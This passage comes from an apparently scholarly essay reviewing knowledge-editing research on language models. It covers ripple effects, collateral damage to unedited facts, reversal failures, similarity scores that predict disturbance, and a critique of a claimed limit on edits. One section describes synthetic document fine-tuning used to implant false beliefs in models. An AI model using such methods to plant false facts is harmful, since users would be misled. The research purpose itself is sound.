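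In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached 72.1% on Llama 3 by planning the new answers for a whole neighbourhood of facts together. AlphaEdit scored 60.5% in their comparison, but they gave every method the neighbouring facts as additional edits. AlphaEdit's score therefore isn't comparable with the 21.0% above, which measures how well a single edit carries over to the facts that follow from it.

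If a consequence of an edited fact has to be edited separately, it behaves like a fact with its own record. This is consistent with separate storage, but also with a superposed memory in which the entries for the two facts are independent.

### Most failures are not the old answer

The previous section suggested that an edit might only add a stronger signal and leave the old record alone. If so, the model should give the old answer when a query fails.

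Cohen and colleagues looked at cases where an edit failed to reach a fact that follows from it. They used three models and two editing methods, ROME and the "Imagine that" prompt, sampled 200 failures for each pairing of model and method, and sorted the answers by hand.

| Model and method | Old answer | No answer, such as "unknown" | Wrong answer or unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ROME | 27% | 31% | 42% |
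| GPT-NeoX, ROME | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| LLaMA, ROME | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |
| GPT-2, prompt | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| GPT-NeoX, prompt | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| LLaMA, prompt | 11% | 71% | 18% |

When a model failed after a ROME edit, it gave the old answer only 20.5% to 27% of the time. In most failures, the edit had changed the model's answer to another wrong one.

These percentages somewhat exaggerate the point, because the sample includes queries from the preservation and relation specificity tests. The old answer is correct on those queries, so none of their failures can appear in the "old answer" column. They make up between a fifth and a third of the benchmark before filtering. If a third of ROME's sampled failures came from them, the old answer would account for 31% to 41% of the failures where the answer should have changed, which is still a minority.

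In the rows for the prompt, nobody had changed the weights, yet most failures were again something other than the old answer. So an odd answer after an edit doesn't prove that the edit damaged a stored fact. A new fact that clashes with everything else a model has learned may be enough to make it answer "unknown". The error analysis is evidence against the idea that an edit has no effect outside its target, but it doesn't show what else the edit changed.

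### Facts that move together

Which related facts does an edit change? Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, propose that it depends on how similarly the network stores them. They measure this with gradients. The gradient of an answer's probability is a list with one number per weight, which gives the rate at which the probability rises as that weight increases. For a fact $x$ with question $q_x$ and answer $a_x$, and a related fact $y$, they define

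$$\text{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

To see why this might matter, write $g_x$ and $g_y$ for the two gradients and take a small training step of size $\eta$ along $g_x$. The probability of the related answer then changes by approximately

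$$\eta\, g_x \cdot g_y = \eta\, \lVert g_x \rVert\, \lVert g_y \rVert\, \text{GradSim}(x,y)$$

A small gradient step that strengthens one fact also strengthens another to the extent that their gradients align. This only roughly predicts the effects of real edits, because they are large and push the model towards new answers, while the gradients being compared are computed for the old answers.

Qin and colleagues compared GradSim with carry-through in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 after ROME and MEMIT edits, and found correlations of up to 0.85. However, their data points fall into two clusters, which they attribute to successful and failed edits. Two clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim barely predicts carry-through within each one. Qin and colleagues also acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation, not a cause.

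Their failure cases are more revealing than the correlation. In each, an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria:

- **Negation.** Asked to complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of", the edited models still answer "Syria". The gradients for the fact and its negation are very similar, and the likelihoods of the two rise almost in proportion.
- **Over-extension.** Asked what language DiCaprio speaks, a model may also answer "Syria". On this question the gradient for "Syria" is much closer to that of the edited fact than the gradient for "Arabic" is.
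- **A second language.** In Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English, edits made in one language mostly failed to show up in the other. The gradient similarities were close to zero.

Qin and colleagues associate all three failures with low similarity, but their own measurements show very high similarity for negation, which spreads the edit's effect to where it shouldn't go. GradSim seems to track whether two answers change together, regardless of whether they logically should.

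Overlapping storage is an incomplete explanation. If it simply made facts change together, high similarity should also predict changes to facts that ought to stay the same, but Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation in the preservation and relation specificity tests.

Results from Huang and colleagues suggest that overlap between keys helps only up to a point. Across five editing methods on GPT-J, related facts changed along with the edited one most often when their keys were moderately close to its key. Very close keys could make this less likely when the related facts needed different new answers. The linear memory in the previous section would lead us to expect this, because an edit to one of two nearly identical keys makes nearly the same change to both values. That is ideal for two names for the same person, such as "Prince" and "Prince Roger Nelson", but not for two questions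 about DiCaprio when the answer to one should be "Syria" and the answer to the other "Arabic".

### When the question doesn't name the subject

ROME stores its edit under the key that the model computes at the end of the subject's name. A question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records does not contain the name "Prince". If the model identifies the founder only after the edited layer, it may not use the edited entry and may instead retrieve his siblings using unchanged weights. This would explain why methods that edit a few early or middle layers have so much trouble with indirect descriptions.

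*MQuAKE* (2023), a benchmark of multi-hop questions, which chain several facts together, provides some support for this explanation. A question might ask for the spouse of a country's head of state after an edit has changed the head of state. On GPT-J with real changes of this sort, every method except fine-tuning installed the edited facts almost perfectly. But accuracy on the multi-hop questions fell far below the unedited model's, and it fell further when thousands of edits were made together.

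Accuracy rose substantially when the edited model wrote out the intermediate facts before answering. Writing "the head of state is..." puts the edited answer in the text, where the model can use it for the next step. *MQuAKE* concludes that edited models "struggle to utilize the edited knowledge internally". The model can recall the new fact and then reason from it in that form, but much of its internal processing doesn't use that form.

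The same edited weights do poorly or much better on multi-hop questions depending on how the model gets to its answer, so a low score doesn't by itself show that the edited fact is missing or that a stored consequence contradicts it.

### Edits that do not reverse

A ROME edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" leaves the reversed sentence unchanged. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) found the same weakness in most of the editing methods it tested.

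The same kind of failure occurs in ordinary training. Language models trained on "A is B" often can't answer with A when asked who or what is B, a failure called the reversal curse. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied models trained to fill in blanks anywhere in a sentence, so that they see both sides of a fact. This training helped, but the improvement depended on making the model predict the source entity explicitly. The study found little sign inside the models of a single representation serving both directions, and the evidence was consistent with a separate entry for each.

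*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that fill in masked words. These models can in principle answer a question in either direction, but an edit written under one key may still have no effect when the question is asked in the other direction. The paper proposes writing the edit under keys from both sides of the sentence.

If this is right, the network's unit of storage is smaller than a belief. Someone who learns that the Space Needle is Seattle's iconic landmark has, by ordinary standards, acquired one belief, even if they recall it more easily when asked one way than the other. A model may be able to give the answer when asked about the Space Needle but not when asked about Seattle's landmark, or the reverse. The model then stores things separately in a sense, but they are links from a cue to an answer rather than the propositions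 that folk psychology treats as separate.

Some models do better. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained models on a dataset of relational knowledge and found that a different internal structure emerged. In a bilinear representation, a relation $r$ acts as a matrix $M_r$ between the vector for the subject, $s$, and the vector for the object, $o$:

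$$s^{T} M_r\, o = o^{T} M_r^{T} s$$

Reading the relation backwards only requires transposing the matrix, so both directions use the same numbers. Kim and colleagues report that edits carried over to the reversed fact and other logically dependent facts only in models with this structure.

Kim and colleagues conclude that an edit's success depends on the geometry of the stored knowledge as well as on the editing algorithm. Their models learned from a specially designed dataset, and a model trained on ordinary text may have this bilinear structure for few relations or none. The result also makes it harder to treat an edit's spread to the facts that follow from it as a sign of separate storage. In a bilinear representation, an edit can reach other facts because they share vectors and matrices with the edited one.

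### Teaching a fact through documents

ROME receives a single sentence and a subject, which is very little to learn from. Researchers can also test whether the method is at fault by teaching a model the new fact through ordinary training text. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes news articles, textbook passages, commentary and other documents that assume the fact is true, and researchers continue training the target model on them.

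*Believe It or Not* (2025) investigates how deeply models believe facts implanted like this. It found that a Llama model judged the documents in many domains to be highly synthetic but still updated its beliefs when trained on them.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared this kind of training with giving models facts in a prompt, including models specially trained to adopt facts from prompts. The 25 document-trained models, each trained on 10,000 documents about one fact, held their beliefs better when a user pushed back over several turns of conversation. We would want a belief to withstand such challenges, and a new answer to one fixed prompt doesn't guarantee that it will.

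These experiments show that the choice of method affects how firmly a model learns a new fact, but they are less useful for testing whether the model infers what follows from it. Thousands of documents written as if the Space Needle stood in Paris will also mention France, the Seine and ticket prices in euros. A model trained on them could learn each consequence directly from the text, much as if someone had edited the consequences in one by one, without deriving any of them. Telling learning from inference would require testing consequences that appear in none of the documents.

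### What should follow from a false fact?

Scoring whether an edit reaches the facts that follow from it requires a right answer for those facts, and often there isn't one. In their paper on belief revision, Hase and colleagues imagine an edit that makes Obama and Trudeau compatriots. They might both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Similarly, an edit saying that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't determine where they live instead. If the moon is made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo missions brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

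True updates can be just as hard to score. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but the size of the change is hard to determine and depends on prior beliefs. A person who hears that the Space Needle is in London can also ask who says so and whether someone moved it, but an edit provides no such context.

The problem also affects RippleEdits. One of its rules infers a person's mother from their sibling's mother. If an edit makes Prince and Nicholas Carminowe siblings, that rule could assign Prince's mother to Nicholas or Nicholas's mother to Prince. The example for relation specificity assumes that Prince's mother stays the same. Dong and colleagues point out the same ambiguity with fathers. When an edit makes two people siblings, either one's father might have adopted the other, and the edit doesn't specify which.

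Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, propose to resolve such cases by stating what stays fixed. Let $K$ be the set of facts that the model accepts before the edit, $E$ the edit, and $B(\cdot)$ everything that follows from a set of facts. They call the facts held fixed the deduction anchor, written here as $A$. The facts to discard, $K^{D}$, and the facts that the model should accept afterwards, $K'$, are then

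$$K^{D} = \{\,p \in K : \neg p \in B(A \cup E)\,\}, \qquad K' = B\big((K \setminus K^{D}) \cup E\big)$$

One draws every conclusion that the anchor and the edit together support, drops every old belief that contradicts those conclusions, and works out the consequences of what remains.

If an edit puts the Eiffel Tower near Tokyo, and we assume for simplicity that nearby things are in the same country, what follows depends on the anchor, the set of facts held fixed. Anchoring only "Tokyo is in Japan" puts the tower in Japan, while anchoring only "The Eiffel Tower is in France" puts Tokyo in France. Anchoring both produces a contradiction, and anchoring neither leaves the country undetermined. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier work tacitly assumes one extreme or the other. They place RippleEdits among the tests that hold fixed everything not in direct conflict with the edit.

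To supply an anchor, they had GPT-3.5 write a short description of an event that would bring about each new fact. Llama 2 answered related questions with more certainty when its prompt contained this description than when it contained only the fact. They also wrote some questions that the event leaves undecided, for which the correct response is "I don't know".

In the error analysis, between 31% and 45% of ROME's sampled failures were answers like "unknown" or "a mystery". RippleEdits counts these as errors, but they were the best available answers where the edit didn't determine the answer.

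But this objection doesn't apply to every failure. If DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria, then "DiCaprio is not a citizen of Syria" is false, whatever other facts we hold fixed. Hase and colleagues also built a test in which every consequence has a definite probability. They trained a model with 83 million parameters on text about an imaginary world of 100,000 facts, where, for example, a person's school makes certain occupations more likely. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same text and used it to calculate the correct answers after each edit by the rules of probability theory.

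The edited model gave the new answer to the edited question every time, and its accuracy on other subjects barely changed. But when an edit should have changed the answer to a dependent question, such as one about occupation, citizenship or sports team, the model got that answer right only 1% of the time. In one case, an edit gave a person a new university, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't make the inference. The model also didn't come to accept the edited sentence when the words "is true" followed it.

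Ambiguity can't explain that 1%. But the training text also stated dependent facts outright, so the model could have memorised a person's occupation, for example, without learning to work it out from the school. The model was also small and had not learned the meaning of "and", "or" and "not" before any edit, and Hase and colleagues accept that a larger one might do better. They list three possible reasons for such failures in general: a poor editing method, a model that can't keep its beliefs consistent, or a model that imitates the people who wrote its training text and has no single set of beliefs to revise. They add that ordinary training doesn't require a model to practise revising its beliefs, because the training data never changes.

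### What Henry may fail to conclude

Propositional modularity allows one belief to change while others that ought to change with it stay the same. Ramsey, Stich and Garon never claimed that a new belief brings its consequences with it. In their example, Henry may infer that his keys aren't in his jacket. "But then again," they write, "he may not." Suppose an edit changes the Space Needle's location to Paris, but the model's output still places it in the United States. That result is no evidence against modularity, and it is at best weak evidence for it, because a superposed memory could behave the same way.

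Modularity does require each belief to play a causal role in producing others. Henry may fail to draw a particular inference about his keys, but he can't fail to draw all of them and still believe that the keys are in the refrigerator. If an edit works only when the question names the subject, and only in one direction, the new fact plays very little of that role. It does play some, since models in *MQuAKE* improve when they write out their steps. An edit's failure to reach the facts that follow from it therefore casts more doubt on whether the edit has installed a belief than on whether the network stores its beliefs separately.

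Egan's point about clusters also applies here, since some consequences aren't optional. Someone who comes to believe that DiCaprio is a Syrian citizen must, barring confusion, stop believing that he isn't one. Of the results in this group, the negation failure comes closest to testing storage, because the edit strengthens two answers when strengthening one should weaken the other. But a model that mostly ignores the word "not" would do the same even if it stored every fact separately. Asking the unedited model negated questions about facts it already knows would help distinguish the two explanations.

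## Why does an edit change facts it was not meant to touch?

Editing a model to place the Space Needle in Paris can also change its answers about the tower's height, other buildings in Seattle, or things with no visible connection to the tower. These side effects are more direct evidence about how facts are stored than an edit's failure to update the facts that follow from it, because changing one separately stored fact shouldn't change another.

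### Four places to look for damage

Researchers check for unintended changes at four distances from the edit. The closest are changes to other facts about the same subject, such as the Space Needle's height, which RippleEdits tests as "relation specificity". Next are changes to facts about neighbouring subjects, such as the other things in Seattle included in CounterFact. Further away are changes to general knowledge, tested with a sample of facts, such as trivia questions, chosen without regard to the edit. The furthest are changes to general abilities, such as doing arithmetic or judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

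An edit that spares facts at one distance from the edited fact may still change facts at another. ROME writes one entry per subject, so it puts the same subject's other relations at particular risk, and CounterFact's tests on neighbouring subjects don't check those relations. If a model can no longer do arithmetic after an edit about a football club, it has lost a skill rather than a stored fact, which suggests that the edit damaged parts of the network that many tasks use.

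### How a lenient test hides damage

CounterFact's test for neighbouring subjects only checks whether the correct answer is still more probable than the inserted one, so an edit can pass it despite greatly changing the correct answer's probability. *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) lists some edits that it describes as having a "minimal" effect on another fact. In Llama 3, making English the official language of Germany shifted the log-probability of "Polish" as the official language of Poland by 1.43. Assuming natural logarithms, the probability rose or fell by a factor of about four. If it fell from 80% to 19%, CounterFact's test would still record no damage, provided that "English" stayed below 19%. In GPT-2 XL, making French the language of Italy changed the probability of "Dutch" for the Dutch Republic by a factor of about eight.

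Average accuracy can also hide damage. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, made 2,000 edits from ZsRE, a set of factual questions, and then asked 11,379 unrelated questions. With an editing method called UnKE, accuracy on the unrelated questions rose from 41.5% to 49.9%, even though 2.95% of the answers went from right to wrong, because another 11.26% went from wrong to right. Those accidental corrections were also changes to facts that nobody meant to touch, but they offset the losses in the accuracy score.

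Many tests also use teacher forcing, which means they give the model the correct beginning of an answer and check only whether it predicts the next token. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, instead let edited models write their answers freely and had another language model judge whether the meaning was right. The table gives their results for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on ZsRE. SCR, a comparison method, looks up the new facts in an external store and leaves the weights unchanged.

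| | New answer, single edit | New answer, sequence of edits | Unrelated questions, single edit | Unrelated questions, sequence of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| ROME | 36.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| MEND | 36.0% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0% | 46.0% | 13.5% | 8.0% |
| SCR | 85.0% | 90.0% | 15.5% | 15.5% |

Ren and colleagues define the score for unrelated questions as agreement with the unedited model. By that definition the unedited model would score 100%, but its reported score is 15.5%, so the figures must reflect agreement with reference answers. Relative to that 15.5% baseline, a single ROME edit made the model get wrong most of the unrelated questions it had been answering correctly.

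That is far worse than others have found for one ROME edit. In the original CounterFact test, the score for neighbouring subjects fell by less than three percentage points. Guo (2026) reports in a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, that Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters retained 99.1% of 5,000 trivia facts. These tests use different models, questions and scoring, so one can't attribute the gap to free generation alone. Also, every score that Ren and colleagues give for this model on unrelated questions is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests they used only about 200 questions.

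### Predicting which facts will move

If collateral change comes from shared storage, it should be possible to predict which facts an edit will disturb by measuring what they share beforehand. Baser and colleagues tried this with a score they call CLaRE. They run the unedited model on a prompt for each of two facts and record the vector $h$ at the last token of the subject's name, at a layer about a third of the way up the stack. The score is the cosine of the two vectors:

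$$\text{CLaRE}(x,y) = \frac{h_x \cdot h_y}{\lVert h_x\rVert\,\lVert h_y\rVert}$$

Unlike the gradient similarity of Qin and colleagues, CLaRE needs only part of one forward pass per fact.

To test the CLaRE score, researchers took 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three models (GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3). They edited one fact in each pair, using five methods including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and measured how much the other changed, both in the log-probability of its answer and in the model's output scores for all possible next tokens. CLaRE's rank correlation with these changes ranged from 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for gradient similarity. Unedited facts with a CLaRE score below about 0.7 hardly changed, and above that level the changes grew steeply.

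These correlations probably overstate how well CLaRE would do on facts picked at random. Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered the full range of disturbance under AlphaEdit, whereas most random pairs would have low scores and little disturbance. Another analysis in the paper, reportedly on the same pairs, gives correlations of only 0.62 to 0.71 for Llama 3, compared with 0.80 to 0.88 in the main results, and they don't explain the difference. A high score also makes disturbance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Denmark's and Sweden's capitals score 0.88 in GPT-2 XL, but an edit that changed Denmark's capital to London changed the probability of "Stockholm" by only about 7%.

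Even with these reservations, the result fits overlapping storage much better than separate storage, because the damage is selective and increases with similarity. But it is stronger evidence of where the edit went than of where the old facts are. A ROME edit affects other subjects to the extent that their keys overlap with the edited subject's key, so damage that increases with similarity shows that subjects overlap at the edited layer. If the model also keeps its original records in other layers, those records could be more separate than the edit is.

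### One subject, or no visible connection

Baser and colleagues distinguish damage to other facts about the edited entity from damage to facts that are only close to the edited one inside the model. The first kind is almost built into the methods they test, because facts about one subject share a key. A left-to-right transformer computes the vector for a word from that word and the ones before it. So if two prompts both begin with "The Space Needle", the vector at "Needle" is identical in both, whatever relation comes next, and the pair's CLaRE score is exactly 1.

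The second kind of damage is more surprising. Baser and colleagues computed CLaRE for all pairs among 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects, linked every pair that scored above 0.7, and looked for densely linked groups. One group in GPT-J contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links joined facts about different subjects. The fact with the most links was Kate Winslet's British citizenship, which had 1,257.

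A fact is much more likely to be linked to the edited one if they share a subject, even though 87.9% of the links were between facts about different subjects. If the 1,149 facts were spread evenly over the 397 subjects, fewer than 0.2% of all possible pairs would share a subject, yet 12.1% of the links did. The real spread is uneven, which raises the 0.2%, but probably not to 12.1%. Facts about other subjects account for most of the links because there are so many more of them, so someone who checks only the edited subject would miss most of the facts at risk.

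Some of these distant links may come from how the prompts are worded. Many put the relation first, as in "The place of burial of Audrey Hepburn is", so the vector at "Hepburn" already reflects the words "place of burial". The collection uses only 212 prompt formats, so two facts about unrelated people could score highly partly because their prompts share a format. The links are also predictions from the score, and Baser and colleagues measured actual disturbance for only a small sample of pairs.

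### When edits accumulate

A single edit usually does modest damage, but a long series can ruin a model. In Guo's measurements, Llama 2 retained 90.8% of the trivia facts after 10 ROME edits, 74.3% after 25 and 58.1% after 50. After 50 MEMIT edits, it retained 72.9%. Ren and colleagues found that 10 ROME edits lowered their reasoning model's average accuracy in mathematics by 2.74 percentage points, and 100 edits lowered it to nearly zero.

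The way edits are made seems to matter as much as their number. When Meng and colleagues made 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, its accuracy on unrelated facts hardly changed. They calculated those edits together, so each was adjusted for the others, whereas an edit in a series is calculated from weights that earlier edits have already changed. The models and tests also differ, but a fixed limit on the number of edits a network can absorb would not easily explain why 10,000 edits caused almost no loss and 50 caused a loss of more than a quarter.

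One explanation of the decline is that keys overlap. Hu and colleagues found some overlap between the keys for different subjects in every layer of every model they measured. In a linear memory, small disturbances can together change an answer that none of them would change alone. If this explanation is right, the damage should begin with the facts most similar to the edited ones and spread as the edits cover more subjects. This explains lost facts well, but it is less obvious why facts about people and places should overlap with the ability to do mathematics.

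Ren and colleagues propose an explanation that doesn't mention facts at all. Take the vectors that a layer produces for $n$ different inputs, and find the directions in which they vary, from the strongest to the weakest. Each direction $k$ has a singular value $\sigma_k$, and the layer's normal signal along it has a typical size of $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. If an edit changes the layer's output by $c_k$ along that direction, the change relative to the normal signal is

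$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

A change that is negligible in a strong direction can overwhelm the signal in a weak one. In layer 10 of Llama 3.1, the largest singular value was 302.6 and the smallest about 0.0000076, a ratio of about 40 million. Ren and colleagues found that one edit could often raise $R_k$ above 1 in many directions. They argue that later layers then receive vectors unlike any they received in training, and that the distortion grows with each edit.

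The formula is sound, but it doesn't show that the distorted directions matter. Ren and colleagues say they don't assume the weak directions carry meaning, and they call their framework a falsifiable hypothesis and not a conclusive theory. A ratio of 40 million also exceeds the precision of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the weakest directions may contain little except rounding error, in which case distorting them would do no harm. They do report that larger distortion went with worse performance on unrelated questions for ROME (a correlation of $-0.91$) and MEMIT ($-0.73$), though the correlation for AlphaEdit was only 0.03. The ROME and MEMIT correlations don't establish causation, because distortion and damage both increase as edits accumulate and would correlate even if neither caused the other.

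If they are right, a model's collapse is poor evidence about how it stores facts. In the same way, a fault in a word processor's display routine would garble every document, even if the program stored each sentence separately. Selective damage after one or a few edits, the kind CLaRE predicts, is more informative than collapse after a hundred.

### Edits that avoid protected facts

AlphaEdit tries to prevent collateral change by limiting the directions in which an edit can alter the weights. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys of facts to protect, and let $\Delta$ be the change to the weight matrix $W$. AlphaEdit projects the update onto directions that are perpendicular to the protected keys, so that

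$$\Delta K_0 = 0 \quad\text{and therefore}\quad (W+\Delta)K_0 = WK_0$$

For every protected key, the matrix then gives the same output as before. The clean edit to the two-weight memory worked in this way. If the protected keys filled the whole space, no direction would be left for the edit, so a method of this kind must either protect a limited set of facts or treat directions that the keys barely use as free. (These are directions among the layer's inputs. The weak directions that worry Ren and colleagues are among its outputs, so using the one doesn't mean disturbing the other.)

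AlphaEdit keeps working through many more edits than earlier methods. In the table above, it still installed 46% of new answers after a sequence of edits that reduced ROME to 1%. Ren and colleagues also found that the reasoning model's performance in mathematics stayed close to its original level after 100 AlphaEdit edits.

This success suggests that facts in the edited layers share weights, but that the layers have spare capacity. ROME's simpler updates should have been nearly as safe if the facts were stored separately, and choosing an update's direction more carefully would only shift the damage to other facts if the layers were full.

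There may not be much room. The score for unrelated questions still fell by about half, from 15.5% to 8.0%. CLaRE also predicted the disturbance from AlphaEdit's edits nearly as well as for the other methods, so facts that resemble the edited one remain at risk. Baser and colleagues compared how far single edits spread and placed AlphaEdit in the middle, with more localised changes from MEMIT and a method called RECT. A list of protected facts can't cover everything a model knows, and the remaining damage might fall mostly on facts that the list omits. Comparing the damage to protected and unprotected facts with equal CLaRE scores would test this.

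### Is there a limit of thirteen edits?

Guo claims to prove that damage is unavoidable. The theorem concerns a matrix that stores $n$ facts in $d$ dimensions, with more facts than dimensions, so that $\alpha = n/d$ is greater than 1. It assumes that the keys are nearly perpendicular, with no two overlapping by more than $c/\sqrt{d}$ for some constant $c$. Any edit that fully changes one fact must then disturb the others, on average, by at least

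$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{d}}\Big(1-\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big) \times \text{the size of the edit}$$

Guo derives a budget from this. If each edit has size $\eta$ and the model tolerates a total disturbance of $\tau$, the number of safe edits is

$$K^* = \frac{\tau\sqrt{d}}{c\,\eta\,(1-1/\alpha)}$$

For Llama 2 this is about 13. Guo calls the result an incompatibility between locality and generalization, where "generalization" means only that the edit takes full effect at its own key. The theorem doesn't cover rewordings of the question, which may have different keys.

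The proof starts from the smallest update that changes the target, which disturbs every fact whose key overlaps with the target's. One can add a correction to cancel the disturbance, but the correction must not change the target, so it has only $d-1$ free dimensions to meet $n-1$ requirements. Guo argues that when there are more facts than dimensions, some requirements cannot be met.

This reasoning is broadly right for keys that point in random directions, because the other keys then fill the whole space and any update changes at least one other fact. But the theorem is false as stated. A counterexample has four facts in three dimensions, with the first key along one axis and the other three spaced 120 degrees apart in the plane perpendicular to it. The overlaps are 0 or 0.5 in size, which meets all the assumptions with $c = 0.87$. According to the theorem, an edit to the first fact must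 move the others by an average of at least an eighth of its size, but an update along the first axis doesn't move them at all. The proof mistakenly treats the assumed *maximum* overlap as a minimum and supposes that a system with more requirements than free dimensions never has a solution.

The figure of 13 also assumes that the disturbances from successive edits all add up in the same direction. If they were independent, they would partly cancel, their typical total would grow with the square root of the number of edits, and the same tolerance would allow about 160 edits. Guo also set the tolerance at the level where the loss of trivia facts becomes measurable, so the predicted limit is unsurprisingly close to the point where ROME's losses become noticeable. Tolerances between 0.05 and 0.15 give limits from 6 to 19 edits.

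Trained models also probably don't meet the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that keys are nearly perpendicular, which for Llama 2 means an overlap of at most 0.017. Most of the CLaRE scores that Baser and colleagues computed were between 0.2 and 0.6, and a noticeable group was above 0.95. CLaRE doesn't compare exactly the same vectors as the theorem, but these scores are far above 0.017. If all keys were as close to perpendicular as Guo assumes, an edit would disturb everything slightly, and there would be little for CLaRE to predict.

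Guo may also have the wrong number of dimensions. The calculation uses Llama 2's overall width of 4,096 and an estimated 2.1 facts per dimension, but ROME edits a matrix whose keys come from a wider layer of hidden units. In GPT-2 XL, that layer is four times as wide as the rest of the model. If the layer is more than 2.1 times as wide, all of Guo's keys could be independent.

Guo reports that predicted and observed limits match closely in several models, from 5 edits in the smallest GPT-2 to 13 in Llama 2. Guo suggests that newer methods exceed the limit because each drops one of the theorem's conditions, for example by storing edits outside the weights. The measurements may well describe how ROME behaves when someone applies it repeatedly, but they don't establish a limit on editing in general.

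### A model with a slot for each phrase

So far, the evidence that collateral change comes from sharing has relied on estimates of overlap inside ordinary transformers. Cai and colleagues studied LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model that lets researchers look up what two edits share instead of estimating it. Alongside the usual layers, the model has a large table of vectors indexed by short sequences of tokens. When a text contains "of Alex", the model retrieves the vector for that phrase and adds it to its computation. The editing method EngramEdit changes a fact by adjusting the vectors for phrases that end with the subject's name, in the original question and four rewordings, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

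After 5,000 CounterFact edits, EngramEdit had adjusted the vectors for 22,778 phrases, only 285 of which were shared by more than one edited fact. Of the edited facts, 433 (8.66%) used at least one shared phrase. The edit failed for 48 of these 433 facts (about 11%) and for one of the other 4,567 (0.02%).

Besides interfering with each other, edits can change facts that nobody edited. Cai and colleagues tested this with 17,534 questions about neighbouring subjects that the model had answered correctly before editing. After 2,000 edits, the model answered 567 of them incorrectly, and 92% of these errors were on questions that contained an adjusted phrase. Of the questions without an adjusted phrase, 0.28% went wrong, and rounding differences between runs may explain those errors. These figures imply an error rate of nearly 30% for questions with an adjusted phrase, roughly a hundred times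 the rate for the rest.

Cai and colleagues also varied the amount of sharing directly, by restricting which phrases EngramEdit could adjust. Short phrases occur in more texts than long ones, so adjusting them affects more facts. Varying the sharing directly is useful because facts that share phrases might be harder to edit for some other reason, such as having common words in their names.

| Phrases adjusted | Edit succeeds | Edit holds in new wordings | Neighbouring facts preserved |
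|---|---|---|---|
| Four tokens | 68.9% | 57.8% | 87.4% |
| Three tokens | 90.3% | 83.2% | 86.6% |
| Two tokens | 98.3% | 96.4% | 84.5% |
| Two to four tokens | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |
| One to four tokens | 99.0% | 96.0% | 74.6% |

The unedited model scored 86.8% on the neighbouring facts. The damage increased with sharing, and it jumped when EngramEdit could also adjust single words. The first three rows also show a tension between locality and generalization, for a simpler reason than the one in Guo's theorem. A phrase that appears in many rewordings of a question tends to appear in other questions too.

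This is the best evidence in this group that sharing causes collateral change, because only the amount of sharing varies while the model and method stay the same. It doesn't show that ordinary transformers have the same problem to the same degree. EngramEdit leaves the main network untouched, so it avoids whatever general distortion repeated edits to the layers may cause. The model's better results could come from that as much as from having separate slots.

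The slots do not guarantee that an edit leaves other facts unchanged, either. On ZsRE, EngramEdit turned 5.25% of unrelated answers from right to wrong after 2,000 edits. MoEEdit, which edits the main network's layers, did this to only 2.30%, although its edits succeeded less often.

The slots belong to phrases rather than facts, so if "of Alex" occurs in questions about both Alex's employer and birthplace, editing one fact may disturb the other. The CounterFact test wouldn't detect this, because its questions are about different subjects. The table most clearly separates one name from another, whereas Henry can forget where his keys are and still remember their colour.

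EngramEdit stores each adjustment as an extra vector that is added to what the model retrieves, so the original table stays unchanged. When Cai and colleagues switched off the adjustments for a fact, about five on average, 5,228 of 5,850 successful answers failed. Switching off the same number of unrelated adjustments caused no failures. Each correction was therefore stored in its own place and had its own effect. With the corrections off, the model on average favoured the original answers again, so the old facts were still somewhere in the model. The experiment doesn't show whether those facts were stored as separately as the corrections.

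## Is the old fact gone after an edit or an unlearning run?

EngramEdit leaves a model's original vectors in place, so the old answers came back when Cai and colleagues switched off its corrections. ROME and MEMIT change the original weights, so they could in principle overwrite the old fact.

### One mask for many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for the old facts by deleting part of the edited weights. They multiplied the matrix that an edit had changed, $\hat{W}$, entry by entry with a mask $K$, a matrix of ones and zeros of the same shape. Each zero in the mask removes the entire weight at that position, both its original value and the change made by the edit.

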